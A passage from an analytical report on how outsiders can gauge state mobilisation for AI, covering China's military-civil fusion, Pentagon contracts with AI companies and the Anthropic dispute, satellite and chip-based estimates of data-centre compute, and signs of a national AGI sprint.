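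Changes in the tracker are poor evidence of changes in China. In 2025 ASPI found that dozens of leading universities had deepened their partnerships with state arms makers, and updated its ratings to reflect the greater risk, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker*. But it was also researching more than 60 institutions in greater depth, and researchers find more links when they look harder. In September 2026 it expanded the tracker to include 16 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. Counting agreements by the year they were signed is a better way to measure a trend.

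The monthly updates also include many kinds of entry. In July 2026 ASPI added a research centre that Tianjin University runs jointly with a subsidiary of the missile maker CASIC, which would count as a joint laboratory on the scale above. In November it added a joint institute of Dalian Maritime University and the University of Strathclyde in Scotland, which on its own shows no military link. ASPI now takes procurement details from WireScreen, so a tracker entry and a WireScreen record may be the same piece of evidence.

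### Does military-civil fusion work?

Analysts disagree about what these links show. Some see a directed system in which the state can call on any firm. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) describes a whole-of-society approach that integrates companies and universities with defence work and has sped up the PLA's modernisation. Tobin's point above that Chinese companies cannot opt out fits this view.

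Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made the best-known case for caution in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that implementation was uneven, that private firms faced barriers, and that Americans exaggerated how far the state compelled companies to take part. The summary by CNAS (2021) still calls the concerns legitimate, because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But it criticises the first Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok, partly as an "active" participant in military-civil fusion, with scant evidence of harm. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) called the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States.

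The two sides therefore agree on what Beijing wants but disagree on how far it has succeeded and by what means. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps answer both questions.

Private firms now play a substantial part in supplying the PLA with AI, and Tengden's TB-001 is one of the first complete military systems known to have come from a company outside the state sector. But the core of the old defence industry is still ahead. Research institutes inside the state-owned groups won 121 AI-related contracts worth $132.9 million, more than the $100.8 million won by all 243 nontraditional vendors together. McFaul and colleagues add that private firms still face high barriers.

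They also say it is unclear whether MCF caused the change. Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was making MCF a national strategy. The policy may have contributed, but Chinese start-ups of every kind were also booming in those years. If the number of other technology firms rose just as fast, MCF explains little of the increase.

Most of the evidence on how the state gets firms to do military work favours Kania and Laskai. Firms bid for this work because it may lead to invitation-only contracts, which can have better margins than civilian sales. The state would have less need to offer these rewards if it normally ordered firms to take part. The travel controls on staff at private AI companies show that officials will use compulsion when they think it necessary, but they don't show that officials assign anyone to military projects.

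This leaves open whether a Chinese firm *could* refuse a military request. A company that expects to lose a dispute with the party will probably agree before anyone issues an order, and Chinese newspapers would probably not report a refusal. We would expect a lack of known refusals whether firms were willing to help or afraid to refuse.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

Analysts can check the method against the United States, where more of the documents are public. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the OpenAI agreement at $1,999,999, or 1% of its ceiling. A foreign analyst who added up the four ceilings might have mistaken the $800 million total for actual spending.

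The announcement revealed little about the work. The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. It describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans for AI. The companies would advise on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and join tabletop exercises, which simulate crises. An amendment of 27 February 2026 added that OpenAI would place its engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations.

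An analyst relying only on public announcements would have graded OpenAI's link to the military as one contract. The records show repeated amendments and staff working side by side, which is close to a joint laboratory. If public announcements understated a link this much in the United States, they may understate links in China at least as badly.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) covers two of the released documents, which indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even if that is right, the drafts are evidence of what somebody in the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to supply, which only the signed contract can establish.

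### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the government threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry for national defence.

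It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act would have worked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the answer depends on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. Such powers are familiar as a way to make a factory fill the army's orders first, but not as a way to make a software company change its terms of use or retrain a model.

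Anthropic held out, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish the company outside the contract.

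On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing.

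Meanwhile, the other companies moved closer to the military. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight firms to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the department had published almost no details of the contracts (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). At the end of August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday unclassified work (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

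| Company | Position in late 2026 | Highest grade on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classified networks, GenAI.mil, engineers placed with the military | Repeat contracts, with some joint work |
| Google; SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | Classified networks, GenAI.mil | Repeat contracts |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Classified networks; a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022 | Repeat contracts |
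| Nvidia, Reflection | Classified networks | At least one agreement |
| Anthropic | Excluded from military contracts, in litigation | A past contract, then a threat of compulsion |

### Close links without mobilisation

On these grades, OpenAI's documented link to the American military is stronger than iFlytek Digital's to the Chinese one. A Chinese contract that put a leading AI company's engineers inside PLA commands would show that the company was serving the military. It would not by itself show mobilisation, though many American analysts would call it proof of fusion. OpenAI signed voluntarily, as did its competitors, and the recorded value of its prototype agreement is trivial compared with the cost of building its models. Armies have always bought from private firms, and they can work closely with a supplier under an ordinary contract.

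Only the two strongest links, assigned work and compulsion, bear directly on mobilisation, because they show a state overriding what firms would otherwise do. In the published record, the clearest attempt to do this to an AI developer is the American threat to use emergency powers within three days. A mobilising government is more likely to make such a threat than one that relies on incentives, so it should somewhat raise the estimate of American mobilisation for military AI, even though the Pentagon blacklisted the developer instead.

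The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic should not much raise an estimate that the United States is mobilising for AI. The dispute was over who sets the limits on a product the military was already using, and the government did not try to move Anthropic's chips or researchers to a state project. The blacklist also deprived the Pentagon of a supplier. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command went on using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after Hegseth's ban. A government trying to get as much AI as it could would have been slower to expel a company whose product its forces still wanted.

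We know about this case because Anthropic could refuse in public, sue and win at least once. In a similar dispute in China, outsiders might see only that a company had stopped winning tenders, that its founder could no longer travel, or that a regulator had suddenly taken an interest in its accounts. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an analyst would need to see several close together, soon after a known military request, before suspecting compulsion.

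## Measuring data centres, chips and power from outside

Contracts and licences show who works with whom, but not how much computing power they have. Analysts estimate computing power from buildings, electricity and chip sales. These estimates can establish whether an announced AI project exists and roughly how large it is. They are much less useful for judging a state's role in the project, because a private company and a government laboratory need the same kind of building.

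### Why large-scale AI leaves traces

An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and network, draws about a kilowatt and turns nearly all of it into heat. A site with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a sizeable town, and equipment to remove the heat.

The non-profit research group Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a factory or warehouse, according to its *Methodology*. Chinese substations are often indoors, so an analyst used to American sites could overlook them. A large building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

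### From a candidate site to a number of chips

The method has four steps:

1. Find a candidate site in news reports, company statements, permits or tenders. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi.
2. Confirm it in satellite pictures. Epoch AI searched one Mississippi county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.
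3. Estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment.
4. Convert the power into a number of chips.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs, but each pixel is ten metres across. An analyst who wants to count cooling fans usually has to buy images with pixels about 30 centimetres across, and each image can cost thousands of dollars.

The third and fourth steps use two formulas:

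IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

H100-equivalents = IT power ÷ power per H100-equivalent

IT power is the electricity the computers themselves can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and it lets analysts compare sites with different chips.

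Analysts can sometimes check estimates of cooling capacity against permits. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using its model, it estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

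An invented site shows how the uncertainty carries through. Suppose an analyst counts 50 chillers, the model gives each a capacity of 2.2 MW, and the overhead is 1.1:

50 × 2.2 MW ÷ 1.1 = 100 MW

100 MW ÷ 1 kW = 100,000 H100-equivalents

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be between half and double the model's figure. The site might therefore have 50 to 200 MW and 50,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

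Errors in practice have been smaller. Epoch AI's model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where one was available. This is not an independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same figures. Epoch AI also estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which would narrow the range in the example to between about 71,000 and 140,000 H100-equivalents.

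Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for the building. Using several independent sources is the best protection against such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

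One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is also only a rule of thumb. The ratios below use power and computing figures from Epoch AI's *Data centers*, *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
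| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt than the H100, and Huawei's do less. The hypothetical 100 MW site would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were like those at Colossus 2, but only 48,000 if they were like Horinger's. If an analyst didn't know which chips were inside and also allowed for the twofold error in cooling, the estimate would range from 24,000 to 240,000.

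### Coverage and errors in two open studies

Epoch AI's database now covers 99 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Much of the database's growth therefore comes from wider searching rather than growth in AI. Most of the sites are in the United States, so a short list of Chinese sites is not evidence that China has few.

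The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check companies' claims. The developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel could conceivably have gone up in those 18 days, but workers were still laying slabs in May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the data centre in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

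The study's other case was xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. One of its three substations was about the same size as another with a published capacity of 150 MW, so the federation inferred 150 MW for it too, which matched the local utility's figures. Epoch AI's cooling model estimated the whole site's power at 200 to 500 MW; the published figure was 300 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, when the company's permits covered 15. An analyst relying on the permits alone would have underestimated the site's power supply.

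The federation concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centres or monitoring finished ones. Its study is not fully independent of Epoch AI's work, because the study's author also helped annotate Epoch AI's images.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

The most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site concerns Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot. Crews began clearing land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Its main evidence was coloured smears over the cooling fans in satellite images. Some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving objects, such as spinning fans, appear smeared.

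The Horinger site had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is about 14% of the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, but only 5.5% of its computing capacity. Comparing Chinese and American sites by electricity alone would make Horinger look more than twice as capable as it is. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share of computing capacity at 7%, which matches the 104,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects once a fourth building opens in December.

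Two assumptions weaken the estimate. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI used the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger development zone, about 76%, which may not hold for Huawei's buildings. It estimated the site's cost at $6.4 billion using the price per watt it uses everywhere, although Huawei's chips may cost more or less than Nvidia's.

Even a perfect survey of Chinese sites would miss some of the computing that Chinese companies use. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that companies still train the leading Chinese models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they access through partners abroad. A Beijing laboratory may therefore depend more on a data centre in Southeast Asia than on one in Inner Mongolia.

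### How small is too small to see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how well outsiders could enforce an international agreement on AI. They conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Large sites are easier to identify because they need cooling equipment that few other buildings have, while a data centre of about 1 MW uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

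The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also very little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because warehouses far outnumber data centres and mistaking even a small share of them for data centres could produce more false detections than real ones.

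The federation is more pessimistic and doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without already knowing where to look. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate confirming a suspected site from searching a whole country. A sprint project would probably need far more than 10 MW, so the lower limit matters more for small military systems.

Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can see a steady demand of 10 MW, but it could come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine rather than a data centre. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Below 10 MW there are too many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

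### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78%) have a known owner. At the time, the data centres that Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI now reports 46%, but outsiders still know the owners of many more chips than they can place in a particular building.

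The total probably refers to H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses that unit for the same data. "Known owner" also sounds more exact than it is, because nobody tracked individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. For xAI, it uses Epoch AI's own data-centre estimates instead, so neither dataset can be used to check the other for that company.

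Chip accounting is weakest for China. Of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers. Epoch AI treats these customers as one group, so an analyst cannot tell whether Huawei, Alibaba or a military laboratory has the chips. Epoch AI also does not explicitly model smuggled chips. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, in October 2026 it began using customs records to estimate where chips are, but smugglers have a strong incentive to keep their chips out of those records.

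### Does China have more than 250 AI data centres?

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by the business-intelligence company Strider and the American policy organisation SCSP, says in its summary that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. Later pages say that the 250 were built or under construction, which is a stronger claim. The figure comes from an analyst at a consultancy affiliated with China's industry ministry.

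TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* and Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, give other counts:

| Count | Date | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2023 | "Intelligent computing centres" | Hanso |
| More than 500 | 2023–24 | Announced projects | TechRadar |
| At least 150 | End of 2024 | Completed projects | TechRadar |
| 106 | March 2025 | Centres at least partly in operation | Strider and SCSP |
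| 101 | March 2025 | Centres announced but not yet in operation | Strider and SCSP |

The weaker version of the claim is very probably true, but data centres are easy to announce. Strider's own search found only 207 centres, including two outside China and some supercomputing centres dating from as early as 2010. Its list of opening dates implies that between 55 and 99 were running in mid-2024. Strider may have missed some, but these counts don't support the claim that China had 250 *working* AI data centres at that time.

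The number of sites is also a poor measure of computing capacity. Strider and SCSP count more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), which they note is far above China's official target for 2025. More than half of that capacity belongs to centres that were not yet running. The other 350 exaflops belong to 94 working centres, but include capacity that those centres had not yet built.

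If all 350 exaflops existed and referred to 16-bit calculations, a common format for AI, the 94 centres would equal about 350,000 H100s, each of which performs about a million billion such calculations a second. That is less than a quarter of Colossus 2's current computing capacity. (If the figures referred to 32-bit calculations, the study's conversion rule would double the total.) The average centre would have fewer than 4,000 H100-equivalents and need less than 10 MW, even with chips as inefficient as Huawei's. Many of China's AI data centres may therefore be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

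### Announced, built, equipped and used

A single "capacity" figure can refer to any of four things. Horinger shows all of them at one site:

| Capacity | Typical evidence | Horinger in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Company statements, permits | As many as 50 buildings, in one unconfirmed report |
| Built | Finished roofs and walls | Building 2 finished, but probably without all its servers |
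| Equipped | Cooling units, chip deliveries | About 76% of racks in the running buildings, if the zone's average applies |
| Used | Heat, electricity demand, operators' figures | Fans turning at three buildings; how busy the chips are is unknown |

American projects also fall behind schedule. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. A 50 MW unit at Vineland, New Jersey, had a reported start date of October 2025, and its cooling equipment was in place. But SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that a survey with a heat-sensing drone found the roof uniformly cold and the unit not running. SynMax sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in finding delays, but a working data centre is unlikely to have a uniformly cold roof.

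In China the bigger problem has been a lack of customers. TechRadar, citing MIT Technology Review, relays Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain* describes many centres in western China as idle or running at 20–30% of capacity. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's utilisation figure of under 5%, but this covered ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

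None of these percentages is reliable on its own, and the government's response is better evidence. Officials have been planning a national network to link underused centres and sell their spare capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought the centres were full.

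China can have idle data centres and still lack computing power. Graylin reported in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories still wanted more high-end chips. A laboratory training a large model needs many good chips in one place, so scattered centres with older or incompatible chips are little use to it. Cheap power does not solve this. Data centres use only 1.68% of China's electricity, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, so an analyst who counted power stations would greatly overestimate the country's AI capacity.

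The half-empty centres are consistent with local governments racing to meet their digital targets, so the building boom is better evidence of state support than of mobilisation. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects the government to work with the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate new production capacity for advanced chips. His forecast deserves more weight than any count of buildings. It would be a sign of mobilisation if officials started deciding which users must wait for chips.

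### Why a located data centre does not reveal its user

Google's Omaha site is among the best measured in the world. Epoch AI knows its owner, has estimated its power and has listed four types of chip inside, but still marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Most leading AI developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the contracts often do not reveal which building a customer uses. In September 2026 Epoch AI began to estimate how much computing five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but a company's total does not identify the customers of any one site.

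Satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Heat-sensing satellites may show that a site is running, because its temperature stays fairly steady all day. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. But chips give off heat whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating a weapon, and the same building may do all three in a week.

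Analysts have to return to documents to learn who uses a data centre. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned companies set up with Huawei, advertises "smart military" services that include drone development and image analysis for combat. Strider and SCSP present it as an example of a data centre that serves the PLA. The advertisement is good evidence that the centre wants military customers, but analysts would need an award notice or a contract to show that it has any. Strider and SCSP also found that 88 of the 856 organisations behind Chinese AI data centres, about 10%, had ties to the PLA, the arms industry or organisations under American restrictions. They counted registration as a PLA supplier as a tie, so the 10% includes organisations that may never have sold the military any computing time.

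## How a concentrated national programme could be identified

An analyst who suspects a national AGI project can seldom tell from a building who uses the chips inside, and so needs other signs. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI was only one Manhattan Project away. Most of their answer concerns the state of the science, so it helps more in judging when a government might be tempted to start a sprint project than in judging whether it has started one.

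### The runway and its six signals

Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew which problems to pay people to solve. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium, and give them to different teams.

Levin and Maas call this divisibility a problem's "surface area". If everything depends on one theoretical insight, the surface area is small and extra money does little to speed things up. The "runway" begins when the surface area of AGI has grown so much that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the job within several years. They accept that there may never be a runway, because one cheap discovery might complete AGI suddenly. They propose six kinds of signal that the runway is near:

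1. **Roadmapped sub-problems.** Researchers can list the problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
2. **A production function.** They can predict how much performance will improve with more chips, data or training time.
3. **Capital intensiveness.** Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on rare insights.
4. **Parallelism.** There are several ways around each obstacle, and teams can try them at the same time.
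5. **Feedback speed.** Researchers find out quickly whether an idea works.
6. **Behaviour of key actors.** Laboratories suddenly seek and attract far more money, or a government becomes more nationalistic about AI research or puts money into opaque partnerships with companies.

All but the last of these signals describe the state of AI science, which is much the same in every country. If researchers can predict what another million chips will achieve, Beijing, Washington and Google all have the same reason to start a sprint. Only the sixth signal, the behaviour of key actors, can point to a particular government, and ordinary rivalry affects that behaviour too. China's travel controls on AI staff and the Pentagon's thinly documented contracts with AI companies would both have set off this signal in 2026, but neither shows that a sprint has begun.

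### Why size no longer gives a state project away

Levin and Maas also offered a benchmark for size, putting the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about 0.4% of US GDP each in their peak years, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build, and the International Space Station cost $11–15 billion a year. They expected an AGI sprint to be 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects and "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". This was reasonable when no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, so anyone who found an $80 billion AI project in 2020 could have concluded that a state was paying for it.

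That inference no longer works. Brookings reports $650 billion of AI spending for four American companies in 2026, more than five times the benchmark of 0.4% of US GDP (about $122 billion in 2025). The companies compete with one another, and part of the money will serve ordinary cloud customers, so the spending is not one project. But their average share, about $160 billion, also exceeds the benchmark.

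China may also have passed it. Bank of America forecast 600–700 billion yuan of Chinese capital spending on AI in 2025, or 0.4–0.5% of a GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. But many separate companies and local governments were spending that money.

An analyst therefore has to look for things that companies cannot do, or would not choose to do, with their own money:

- **Pooled compute:** chips that belonged to competitors now work for one project.
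- **Legal compulsion:** the state orders firms to supply something or to stop supplying others.
- **Priority over other users:** suppliers serve the project first and everybody else waits.
- **Reassigned staff:** specialists leave several employers for the same project, on instructions.
- **New secrecy:** people stop discussing work that they used to publish or advertise.

The Manhattan Project shows how visible a programme's priority for supplies can be to those it affects. The project held the highest wartime supply rating, AAA, which put its orders ahead of other buyers'. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind its magnets.

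### How large an American project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what a national AGI project could achieve by the end of 2027, partly because the US commission had called for one. They assumed that the government would consolidate private companies' chips and spend 0.4–0.8% of GDP, or $122–244 billion, a year. NASA's spending reached 0.8% of GDP at the peak of Apollo. That is double the figure Levin and Maas use, probably because it includes NASA's work outside Apollo.

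Berg and Ho estimated the computing power in two ways. In one, they assumed that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to things other than hardware, and that chips provide 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If all the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. That is about 5,700 times the number used to train GPT-4, which Berg and Ho round up to 10,000.

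The other method projects Nvidia's American sales and assumes that the government takes over nearly all the chips. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents, about 18 times as many as at Colossus 2. With the same assumptions about speed and duration, these chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ calculations. That is closer to the 2 × 10²⁹ in the article's introduction than to the 3 × 10²⁹ given later.

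The weakest figure is the one for electricity. Berg and Ho put the project's demand at 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Their assumptions make it possible to reconstruct the steps:

27 million × 1.275 kW per H100 × 1.1 for cooling ≈ 38 GW

38 GW, roughly halved because newer chips are more efficient ≈ 18.5 GW

18.5 GW × 0.4 utilisation = 7.4 GW

The last step is a mistake, or at best very optimistic. A utilisation of 40% means that the chips perform 40% of the calculations they theoretically could, partly because they spend time waiting for data. It does not mean that they draw 40% of their maximum power. A chip draws most of its rated power during a training run even when it is calculating well below its limit, and the site needs enough supply for peak demand. Without that step, the figure is about 18.5 GW.

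Colossus 2 supports the higher number. It has 0.84 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 27 million H100-equivalents would need almost 23 GW at the same rate, before cooling. A total of 7.4 GW would leave only 0.27 kW for each.

This correction weakens the article's claim that electricity would not hold the project back, but it would make the project easier to detect. The 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that Berg and Ho expected companies to add in 2027 would cover less than half of the 18.5 GW needed. They also considered expanding an existing project in Texas or Pennsylvania. At 7.4 GW, the expansion would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, beyond what was already planned. At 18.5 GW, it would take about 10% or 29%, and people living nearby would notice if a government diverted more than a quarter of Pennsylvania's generating capacity.

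Berg and Ho suggest that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders for generators ahead of other customers' and to requisition power from nearby plants. Either step would produce legal orders, disappointed customers and probably lawsuits.

### Traces of three forms

A sprint need not look like Los Alamos. Levin and Maas point out that it could involve secret support for private firms, or sites scattered across a country. The expected traces depend on the form:

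| | Open state project | State direction of private firms | Secret dispersed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A line in the budget | Large state orders or guarantees, unexplained company revenue | Hidden in other budgets |
| Compute | A few very large new sites | Existing sites change users | Many ordinary-looking sites, and chips that nobody can place |
| Legal powers | A law or decree that names a leader | Orders to firms, court cases, warnings to investors | Secrecy rules, few published orders |
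| Other users | Published rules on who comes first | Late deliveries, higher rents, cancelled contracts | Shortages without an obvious cause |
| Staff | Public recruitment | Same employer, different work; product launches slip | Specialists drop out of public life or use false employers |
| Likely first source | The government itself | Customers, investors or employees | An insider |

Satellite analysts are most likely to miss a programme in which the state directs private firms. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American chips under one organisation would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five without any new construction. The roofs, cooling fans and substations would look the same before and after the takeover. But thousands of businesses that rent those chips would lose access to them, and listed companies would have to explain the loss to their shareholders.

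The same sign should be even clearer in China, where chips are scarcer. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to Chinese customers, fewer than Colossus 2 has. A state project that took half a million of them would leave about 600,000 for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad would soften the shortage, but Chinese AI companies would probably still release fewer models, raise prices or complain.

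A secret effort could avoid large sites. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advances in distributed training could let several groups of about 5,000 chips jointly carry out one large training run. Half a million chips would fill a hundred such sites, many of them using close to or less than 10 MW, the level at which satellites start to miss data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for hidden buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and half a million missing chips would leave a large gap in their sales records. Tracking would work less well for chips that a state makes itself, because foreigners cannot inspect its factories.

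Research needs far less hardware than a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that developers worked out around half of the new techniques in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Nobody could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that wanted a working AGI would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to detect the later stages of a secret project than the beginning.

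### If AI does the research

Scientists who stop publishing can reveal a secret project, as Flerov found in 1942. AI systems that do research could make this sign much less reliable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so colleagues would notice if several hundred disappeared. AI systems are "trivially copyable", have no publication record to interrupt and are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Scher expects them to take over much more of the research within several years.

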